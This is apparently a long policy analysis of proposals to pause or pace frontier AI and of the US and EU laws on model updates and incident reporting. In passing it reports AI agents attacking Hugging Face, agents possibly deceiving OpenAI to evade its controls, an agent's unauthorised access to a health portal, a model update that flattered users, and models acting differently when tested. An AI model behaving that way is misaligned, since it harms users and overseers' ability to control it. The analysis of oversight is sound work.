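The fourth principle targets recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design better versions of themselves with little or no human involvement. How much a wait would slow this depends on how often new models arrive. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026, roughly a month or two apart. If each had counted as much more capable than the last, a 90-day wait would have kept Anthropic's capability researchers at least one model behind the newest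 for most of that period. But a company that improves its models in small steps could argue that none is "much more capable", so the law would need to compare models against a fixed baseline, as safety reviews do.

### OpenAI's limits and the perplexity yardstick

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman propose limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. They reason that people might not be able to control even a perfectly aligned AI if they could no longer understand it. The limits could rise as safety techniques and people's abilities improve. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), Altman expects monitoring and alignment to determine the pace at first, and thinks society will soon have to decide how much smarter than people it is comfortable letting AI become.

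They favour perplexity, alongside other tests, as a measure of capability. As a model processes a text, it assigns a probability to each token (a word or word fragment) that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities, so a lower score means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the standard choice in this field, a score of *L* means that the model typically gives the correct token a probability of e^−*L*. Its uncertainty is then about the same as in a choice between e^*L* equally likely options.

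The scores in this table come from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The other two columns follow from the formula.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Equally likely options | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% |
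| Range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | 50% |

Small improvements in the score have come with large changes in what models can do, and Pachocki says nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which score. He doesn't know what will appear in the 0.68–0.70 range either, but he expects models to become harder to audit there. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to monitors that read a model's written reasoning.

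Perplexity has an advantage over computing power as a yardstick because it also reflects improvements in training methods. Its biggest weakness is that it captures little of what happens after pre-training. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. If the industry had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly beyond GPT-4's score, OpenAI could have made most of its progress up to late 2025 without reaching it.

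Companies' scores are also hard to compare because their models divide text into tokens differently. If two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200, the one that divides it into 250 tokens scores 0.8 per token and the one that divides it into 200 scores 1.0. Dividing the loss by the number of characters would remove this difference, but the models' training data would still differ. OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code, which outsiders can't normally see. Companies can still compare models if they cooperate. Microsoft measured its MAI-2 Base model on the same data and got 0.819, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model, 卜 reported.

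A binding limit would also give companies a reason to score badly. A developer could leave some code out of pre-training, get a worse score on the code test, and teach the model to program afterwards. Any agreed limit would therefore need several tests, including some that developers couldn't see in advance.

OpenAI has not proposed a value for the first limit, a body to verify it or a penalty for crossing it. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the milestone for going further is undefined. Until someone fills these gaps, two companies could endorse the plan and mean quite different things by it.

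### Who has to prove what

Supporters of a halt first argue that developers should bear the burden of proof, just as a drug company must show that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it. Amodei promises to stop if he comes to believe that AI can't be built safely, so a company that is unsure would continue under his rule but stop under the Statement on Superintelligence. Altman and Brockman would also place the burden on developers, but only when a model reaches a threshold.

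The best reply to the comparison with drug approval is that a drug company knows which trials it must pass, while no accepted test exists for a frontier model, so requiring proof of safety amounts to a ban. Supporters of a halt can answer that the lack of a test is a strange reason to allow a dangerous activity. Both points hold, so the remaining question is how much danger justifies waiting for a test to exist.

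Supporters also argue that a company can resume development after a needless pause, but nobody can undo a catastrophe. Amodei's own warnings give this argument some support. He fears that within 6 to 12 months, a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. People could recover from that, but he expects the possible damage to keep growing if AI becomes more powerful without better guardrails. Opponents reply that a halt can also do permanent harm, because people who need new treatments could die or an authoritarian state could take the lead.

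### METR's evidence that progress has sped up

The case for slowing down is more urgent if capability is advancing faster than safety. METR examined Anthropic's pace from 12 August to 29 October 2026, using internal data and about 15 interviews. It published its findings on 5 November, and thezvi quotes them at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

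METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it very tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. On that estimate, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate. In informal polls, staff using the newest internal model reported being around 12 times as productive, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. One person's faster work also doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

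The index may exaggerate progress because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and growth before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Readers can't examine much of the other evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said publishing the causes of the speedup would risk giving others a roadmap for going faster. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reported that METR does not accept payment for its work. This makes METR's judgement more credible but doesn't replace the missing evidence.

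If safety researchers need a year to prepare for models that are two years away, doubling the pace of development leaves them no time to spare. AI can speed up safety research too, and METR did not measure whether safety had kept up. Pachocki expects AI to contribute significantly to alignment and monitoring, but not quickly enough to make it safe to accelerate pre-training as much as possible.

METR found no major bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, although it had little confidence in this conclusion. Its findings support slowing down more directly than stopping. If the old pace was safe, halving the present pace would be enough. Anyone who wants a halt must also argue that the old pace was already too fast, or that companies can't control the pace without stopping.

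### Rivals, delay and stored-up computing power

Amodei's main objection to a pause is that authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. This is a serious objection to a halt by one company or country, but much weaker against a halt that includes China. thezvi asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei also says that the United States has other ways to restrain China, such as controls on chip exports, and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. If so, a short American pause might shrink the lead without eliminating it. An indefinite halt would eventually eliminate any lead unless China stopped too.

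Halting development would also delay treatments that could save lives. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and his father died of a disease for which researchers found a cure a few years later. If advanced AI would save 10 million lives a year, a one-year delay would lead to 10 million deaths, while extinction would kill about 8 billion people. Counting only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than one in 800. Even if AI could prevent all of the roughly 60 million deaths each year, the threshold would be about one in 130.

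People who put the risk of extinction at one in 10,000 should therefore reject the delay, while those who put it at one in 10 and think a year of safety work would remove a tenth of it should accept. On this crude calculation, the disagreement is about how large the risk is and how much of it extra time would remove. A halt on training more powerful models would leave existing ones available for medical research.

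Another objection is that computing power would build up during a halt. If the amount available for the largest training run doubled every six months, developers who stopped for two years could restart with 16 times as much. They might then jump to a model far more capable than any they had studied, instead of learning from several smaller steps. Governments could prevent this by lifting the limits in stages, with tests at each stage. That works only for developers who obey, and a larger stock of chips would let a secret project get further before anyone noticed.

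Safety researchers also need capable models to study. Amodei argues that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive people in significant ways. He compares studying their alignment to learning human psychology from bacteria. But he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", and thinks an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the risk. This objection to a halt is therefore much weaker now. However, future models may fail in ways that present ones don't, so researchers would eventually need to study somewhat stronger models under tight controls.

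### A game between two companies

A simple game shows why companies may keep racing even if they would all prefer to pause. Two companies each choose to pause or continue without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the company's own payoff, and the second is its rival's.

| | Rival pauses | Rival continues |
|---|---|---|
| **Company pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Company continues** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

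If the rival pauses, the company gets 4 by continuing and 3 by pausing. If the rival continues, it gets 1 by continuing and 0 by pausing. Continuing is better in both cases, so both companies continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose a company that continues while its rival pauses gets only 2, perhaps because customers distrust a company that ignores a pause. If the rival pauses with probability *q*, pausing is worth 3*q* on average, and continuing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + *q*. Pausing is at least as good as continuing when 3*q* ≥ 1 + *q*, or when *q* is at least one half.

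Trust matters in this second game because each company will pause if it thinks the other probably will, and race if it expects the other to race. Better information about rivals' standards, which Altman and Brockman say OpenAI lacks, could therefore solve the problem. It could not do so in the first game, because a company certain that its rival had paused would gain the most by racing.

Verification can change the first game if the companies agree that each may resume when it catches the other cheating. Suppose evaluators detect cheating with probability *d*, early enough for the other company to catch up, so that both get a payoff of 1. A company that cheats on a pausing rival then gets 4(1 − *d*) + *d*, or 4 − 3*d*, on average. If *d* is more than one third, this is less than the 3 it would get by pausing.

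The deceived company's average payoff also rises, from 0 to *d*. Pausing is then the better choice when *q* is greater than (1 − *d*)/2*d*.

| Chance of catching a cheat in time | How likely the rival must be to pause |
|---|---|
| One third or less | Pausing never pays |
| 50% | More than 50% |
| 67% | More than 25% |
| 90% | More than about 6% |

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step in making pacing commitments verifiable, and in this game fairly imperfect evaluators would be enough. They would have to work quickly, though, because at twice the old pace of development, a developer that cheats gains the same lead in half the time.

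A law can do more than an agreement to make companies pause. If a government fined any company that continued development, and the fine lowered its score by 2 points, a company that continued would score 2 if its rival paused and −1 if its rival also continued. A company that paused would score 3 if its rival paused and 0 if its rival continued, so pausing would be the better choice in both cases. This is a good reason to prefer Amodei's reliance on law to OpenAI's reliance on shared standards, at least for companies that the law can reach.

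Trust is harder when more companies are involved. International Business Times names four rivals that would have to accept OpenAI's limits: Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit. If each were 80% likely to comply, independently of the others, the chance that all four would comply would be only 41%. Also, the payoffs include only what companies gain or lose. If an accident would mainly hurt other people, a race that both companies find acceptable could still be terrible for everyone else.

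### Too weak, too convenient or too much government

Some critics think pacing concedes too much. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, Casar wrote that "we must ban AI too powerful for humans to control". thezvi supports several of the five principles but doubts that required risk reports and audits would constrain a company that wanted to evade them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* argues that Anthropic has understated both the risks and the extraordinary barriers to controlling them. High barriers increase the danger but also make a worldwide ban harder to enforce.

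Others suspect the companies' motives, for opposite reasons. In *Anthropic self-improvement, pause*, the blogger manton (2026) finds it convenient for Anthropic if competitors stop developing while its billions of dollars in revenue keep coming in. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American that he did not think Anthropic's call was genuine, and that Amodei wanted "to keep going full speed ahead". METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its pace seems to support him, though speed alone can't settle whether a company is sincere. In the prisoner's dilemma, a company that sincerely wants everyone to pause still races until the others stop. Its support for a law that would bind it as tightly as its rivals is better evidence of sincerity.

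Manton's suspicion is more useful as advice on how to write the rules. A general freeze would protect whichever companies were ahead when it began, while a limit on capability would let smaller developers catch up with the leaders and would burden the leaders more.

President Trump and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also oppose slowing down, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported Amodei's September call, according to The Indian Express. The Cato Institute's *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* reviews an outline by Senator Maria Cantwell and argues against heavy regulation. It argues that voluntary guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, is better because the agency develops it with industry and keeps revising it. It also warns that different rules in each state would harm companies, whereas Amodei wants states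 to remain free to go beyond federal law.

Flexible guidance suits the field because tests go out of date within months, and a law that fixed today's perplexity scores as limits could soon be obsolete. But voluntary guidance does not change the payoffs in the first game. It could persuade companies to pause in the second game, where each needs only some confidence that the others will pause too. Congress could combine the two approaches by requiring companies to meet a standard and letting the agency revise the tests.

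## What the law requires before an updated model is released

No law in the United States or the European Union requires companies to get a regulator's approval before they release an updated frontier model. The laws passed so far mostly require companies to publish a safety policy, follow it and report on their models. The EU's law is the only one written for frontier AI that lets an authority order a company to withdraw a model.

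Suppose a company with annual revenue above $500 million has spent a month retraining a model that customers already use, and the new version is better at finding flaws in software. The company plans to replace the old version on Monday and keep the same name. What it must legally do before then depends on where its customers are.

### California: a report by the moment of release

California's *SB 53* (2025) has applied since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, so an update can bring a model under the law. For example, a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and retrained with another 2 × 10^25 reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^26 and is covered. The law doesn't mention distillation, so a small model trained to imitate a large one may stay below the threshold even if it is very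 capable.

A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful supervision, or escaping human control. The duty to comply matters most because it makes the company's promises in the framework legally binding.

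For Monday's release, the main duty is a transparency report, which the company must publish before or when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report gives the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and how far outsiders took part. An ordinary system card can serve as the report. The company could therefore publish the report and switch the models at the same time on Monday, before anyone outside had read it.

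An updated model might not need a report, because the California Legislature left "substantially modified" undefined and told each large developer to describe in its framework how it decides what qualifies. The company could choose a test based on computing power or on danger scores. It could also compare each update with the previous release, which would let small updates go unreported. The state's Department of Technology must review three of the law's definitions every year, but "substantially modified" is not among them. Because the reporting duty applies to versions of a model, a rewritten system prompt or a weaker filter probably doesn't count unless the company's framework includes it.

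A company can also change the framework, but it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The law therefore seems to allow a company to loosen a rule, release a model that the old rule would have blocked, and explain the change weeks later.

Use by the company's own staff does not count as deployment, so the company does not have to publish a report on it. Instead, large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments of the risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. Staff could therefore use the retrained model for weeks before the state receives a summary covering it.

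### Incidents, staff reports and fines

Developers must report a critical safety incident to California within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The Hugging Face attack apparently injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only if the agents had deceived OpenAI to get around its controls in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk. Because the deadline runs from discovery, the 54 days OpenAI took to notice its agent's access to the Australian health portal would not have counted toward it.

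SB 53 protects employees whose job is to manage these risks if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law to the attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal channel, with monthly updates on the company's response. Their reports could reveal a rushed review that the company left out of its transparency report. An engineer outside the safety staff who notices the same problem has to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

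Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can't exceed $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the law's top tier. The law gives no official the power to delay or withdraw a model.

Legislators knew they were choosing a mild law in SB 53. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis called it "a very light-touch approach" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have banned companies from releasing a covered model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

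### New York and Illinois: faster reports and outside audits

New York's governor signed the state's RAISE Act in December 2025 and a negotiated replacement text in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The version legislators passed in June 2025 banned unreasonably risky releases, much like California's SB 1047. The replacement dropped that ban, so New York, like California, considered a rule that could have stopped an update but adopted disclosure requirements instead.

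From 1 January 2027, the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* will require the same transparency report as California for Monday's model, and will also let the company decide what "substantially modified" means. Unlike California's law, it requires a company to report a critical incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, raises the fine to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to run the scheme. The office can write rules to carry out the law and consider further reporting requirements, and could perhaps use this power to clarify which updates need a report.

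New York also forbids large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This requirement works like a business registration rather than a licence. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and the law gives the office no power to reject it on the grounds that a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day.

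Illinois goes further with SB 315, which the governor signed in early July 2026. It is the first state to require an independent audit of a developer's compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits start in January 2028. The law also requires a report before a company deploys a new or substantially modified model (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). SB 315 takes effect in January 2027, but the duty to have a framework doesn't begin until 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An earlier analysis, McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, gives the same start date for transparency reporting.

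The Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026) lists the same 72-hour and 24-hour deadlines for reporting incidents as New York's law. Illinois's emergency agency and attorney general will both receive the reports.

An annual audit could establish whether a company ran the tests it promised in its framework and applied its own definition of "substantially modified" consistently. Neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to check how consistently it applies that definition. An annual audit can't stop the release of an update, because the auditor may not review the update until months later.

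### Europe: an assessment first, and a power to withdraw

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must evaluate these models, reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out the details. Signing it is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, but Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

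Signatories to the Code send a Model Report to the Commission's AI Office by the time a model goes on the market. The report has to explain why the model's risks are acceptable, and the company must update it if something materially undermines that explanation. OpenAI gives three examples: post-training that materially changes the model's capabilities, new uses or integrations that materially increase risk, and a serious incident. Under the Code, changes in how a model tends to behave also count. An update that made a model more deceptive could require a new report even if its scores for dangerous skills stayed the same.

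The Code's deadline is stricter than California's. If the company's own change to a model undermines the old explanation, the company must complete a full risk assessment and update the report before it puts the changed version on the market. If better hacking skills undermined the explanation for Monday's model, the company would have to finish the assessment by Monday or postpone the release. But the company first judges for itself whether the explanation still holds, and it might reasonably decide that the existing safeguards still suffice.

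Signatories also have to reconsider the reports on their most capable models every six months. OpenAI lists three cases in which it won't update a report at this review: the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, it plans to release a more capable model within a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer under the Code. The second exception could often apply to companies that release models every month or two, but the new model would need its own report.

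Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and request that a provider reduce a risk or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission would normally act against a flawed update only after customers had it.

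| Law | Changes that count | Duty before release | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Power to block or withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | New or "substantially modified" models, by the company's own test | Publish a report, at the latest on release | The company; the attorney general can sue later | $1 million per violation | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Same, plus a current registration | The company; a state office receives incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million per repeat violation | None on safety grounds |
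| Illinois SB 315, in stages from January 2027 | New or substantially modified models | Publish a report | An independent auditor, yearly from 2028 | Civil penalties | None |
| EU AI Act and Code | Changes that materially undermine the case for accepting the model's risks | Complete a full assessment and update the Model Report | The company, then the AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can require restriction, withdrawal or recall |

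All four laws require disclosure, although the EU's Model Report goes to officials and the public may see only a summary. The three state laws also require large companies to follow their own published policies, and signatories of the EU Code commit to something similar. Only the European Commission can take a model off the market under a law written for the purpose. The US government used export controls to force Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 in June, but those controls contain no test of whether an update is safe.

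### Policies written for the regulator

When a law makes companies follow their own policies, they have a reason to choose carefully which policy it covers. In May 2026, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under SB 53 and as a public summary of the framework it keeps for the EU Code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains a separate document. OpenAI (2026) calls that document the foundation of its approach and says it includes practices that go beyond current legal requirements. Anthropic similarly published a Frontier Compliance Framework for California in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary policy.

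One criticism is that companies can put their most demanding promises in the document that the law doesn't enforce. OpenAI's two documents partly support this criticism. Both describe the same extreme level of hacking ability, labelled "Critical" in the Preparedness Framework and "Tier 3" in the legal document. The Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt development at that level, but the legal document omits this requirement. It commits OpenAI not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable, which would still let the company continue training it.

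The legal document is also vague about updates. SB 53 requires a framework to describe how the company decides whether a model has been "substantially modified", but the document never uses that phrase. Its clearest rules on updating a report apply to models covered by the EU's Act. OpenAI adds that it "may from time to time" run lighter tests, for instance when it releases an updated model. A Californian official would have little text to rely on to show that Monday's update needed a report.

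The legal document requires more in other respects. It covers harmful manipulation, such as influence operations, and sets separate danger levels for loss of control, though OpenAI describes much of this work as exploratory. The company must also record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and what could invalidate that reasoning.

A fair defence of keeping two documents is that if every promise became enforceable, a cautious lawyer would delete the ambitious ones, and the public would lose a useful statement of what the company thinks it should do. SB 53 also gives the voluntary policy some legal weight, because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever the company makes them. But the ban exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, and a company that drops a promise it made sincerely has not necessarily lied.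 A simple improvement would be for companies to mark each commitment in their voluntary policies as legally binding or not.

### How regulators handle updates to medical devices and cars

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also regulates retrained AI, in products such as software that reads medical scans. A manufacturer normally has to apply to the FDA again for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since a 2022 change in the law, it can instead submit a predetermined change control plan when it first applies. The plan describes the expected changes and their risks, how the manufacturer will retrain and test the software, and what results each new version must achieve. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can release updates that follow it without applying again.

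For example, the plan for a hypothetical program that detects strokes in brain scans might allow retraining on scans from more hospitals, provided that each version finds at least 92% of strokes and wrongly flags no more than 10% of healthy patients. A version that found 91% would fail, even if it was much better at other things. A version meant to detect tumours would fall outside the plan and need a new application.

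United Nations Regulation 156 governs software updates to cars in the EU, Japan and other countries that have adopted it. Carmakers must first get a certificate, valid for at most three years, showing that they have a sound system for managing updates. For each update, they must record which vehicles will receive it, confirm that it is compatible with them, and work out whether it affects anything the authorities approved, such as braking. If it does, they may need the approval authority's agreement before they send it out. Approved software has an identification number, so an inspector can check which version a car is running. If an update sent over the air fails or stops halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or put itself in a safe state.

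AI companies could adopt several of these practices now:

- **Pass marks set in advance.** An authorised plan would have fixed the standard for Astra's safeguards before anyone knew the results.
- **An identification number for the whole system.** If it covered the instructions and filters as well as the weights, an inspector could tell which version of a chatbot people were using.
- **A recorded decision about every update.** The company would have to say which earlier safety findings the change might affect, even when it concluded that the answer was none.

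Change plans would suit misuse filters particularly well. A plan could let a company retrain a filter within hours of discovering a new attack, as long as the new version still blocked a set share of known attacks and did not block too many harmless requests.

Retraining the model itself is much harder to fit into such a scheme. A stroke detector performs one task, so its maker can test most of what matters. A general-purpose model performs thousands, and the research on emergent misalignment found that narrow training can change its behaviour in unrelated ones, so no list of expected changes or affected functions would be complete. A general-purpose model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently, which a stroke detector doesn't do.

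Both schemes also start with a product that a regulator has already examined. No regulator has approved a first version of a frontier model, so an official would have no approved version to compare an update with. The rule about restoring a car's software protects against failed installations. It would not have covered OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users, because that update installed correctly.

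### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The leading federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bring the United States closer to the European position. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it with four others on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Like the state laws, the bill would require companies to publish a report before or when they release a new or substantially modified model. It would also require the Commerce Department to write criteria for "substantial modification" within 180 days, so companies would no longer define the term themselves.

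The bill's definition needs work because it doesn't mention retraining. It refers to a significant change in how a company deploys a model, such as publishing its weights, letting customers fine-tune it or adding a feature. These examples closely resemble one of the four in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Monday's retrained model would reach the same customers in the same way as before, so it may not count as such a change. Officials could treat it as a new model, but naming retraining in the text would be safer.

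The bill would require the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire a government-licensed verification organisation. The organisation would report at least every six months on whether the company's protections are adequate, which the bill defines as enough to make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. People who disagree about the risk will reach different answers when they apply this standard.

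If a material change to a model invalidated the last favourable finding, the organisation would have seven days to report it. The company would have seven days to say how it would respond, and the organisation another seven to judge that response. The model could stay in service throughout. If the organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

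The Secretary could then issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to about 45 days in most cases. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed on new findings. The order would also cover versions the company had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, so the company couldn't avoid it by releasing a slightly retrained copy. Violating the order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully violated it could go to prison for up to ten years.

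The bill would be the first American law written to let an official halt work on a frontier model. Unlike the campaigners' proposals, it would put the burden of proof on the government, which would have to show that a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. If nobody knew whether it did, the company could continue. The bill would also make this the only procedure the government could use to restrict a model on that ground. If the bill had been law in June and officials had justified their action against Fable 5 by citing such a risk, they would have had to follow this procedure instead of using export controls.

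The bill would also widen the definition of a reportable incident to include any loss of control over a model, even if it hurt no one. Under that definition, OpenAI would probably have had to report its September network incident within 72 hours.

### The dispute over state laws

The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws. The bill forbids states to "adopt or enforce" such rules, which suggests that it would also block existing laws, though the word "new" leaves room for argument.

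On 19 November Trahan released an outline that reverses much of this. It proposes "floor preemption", which would let states keep laws more protective than the federal one, but she had not published the full text as of 29 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The change suits the incoming Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November, although it is unclear what they will do about AI, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The present bill lapses when the current Congress ends in early January, so its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

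An earlier draft by Obernolte and Trahan, described in June in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), would have overridden state laws for three years. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, was still arguing against a three-year override at a panel on 1 December, saying "Three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). On the same panel, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade group, said that companies need a harmonised national approach and that conflicting rules are hardest on small businesses. His objection is weaker against the frontier laws than against state AI laws in general, because the frontier laws' heaviest duties fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, and the three states largely copied each other. Davis Wright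 Tremaine considers the result a national standard in practice.

President Trump's administration has tried to limit state AI laws without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court, and in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override some of them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) notes that none of these measures is a statute. Political pressure has achieved more. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the White House told Utah's Senate leader in February 2026 that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill on frontier AI, and the bill then died in the Senate.

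As of early December 2026, the state laws still stand. If Congress sets a minimum standard that states may exceed, someone will have to decide which state rules are more protective, and this may be difficult even for audits. Illinois requires a yearly check on whether a company followed its own policy. The FRONTIER Act would require the same check, and for the largest companies a licensed organisation would also judge whether the policy was good enough, so the federal rule would probably replace Illinois's audit rule. A state that let its officials block an unsafe update before release would have a strong claim to keep its law.

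## Whether companies keep their commitments, and what courts can do

California requires large developers to follow the safety policies they publish, and New York and Illinois will soon do the same. Those policies leave out many of the industry's best-known promises. In 2026, state attorneys general and nonprofits asked courts to restrain the companies under older laws against misleading or endangering the public. Three of these requests, if granted, would stop some or all development of new models.

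### Three pledges without a penalty

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight promises to the White House. They agreed to have staff and outside experts test models before release, to guard unreleased weights against theft, and to publish a report on the abilities and limits of each significant new model. Because the reporting promise covered only "significant" models, a company could skip the report for a routine update. Nine more companies signed over the following year.

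The pledge companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 went further. Sixteen companies, later joined by four more, agreed to publish safety frameworks by February 2025 and to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable. They also pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds. This is a conditional commitment to halt, but each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had reached them.

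On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for companies to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though NDTV Profit reported that Trump called it "morally binding".

A company that breaks one of these pledges risks bad publicity and annoying the government that arranged it. Under the first two pledges, nobody was assigned to decide whether a company had broken its word. Trump said he would appoint someone to oversee the Accord, but the Accord includes no penalties for that person to impose.

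### What the scorecards measure

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 signatories of the 2023 pledge on what they had made public about each promise. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

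A company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would also score zero. The study therefore shows that outsiders couldn't confirm that most companies were keeping this promise, not that 11 companies broke it. OpenAI's high score likewise reflects how much the company disclosed.

The Seoul pledge is easier to check because it had a deadline and required a document. METR counted 12 companies with a published framework in 2025, although 20 had signed the pledge. xAI published a draft in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and released it in August.

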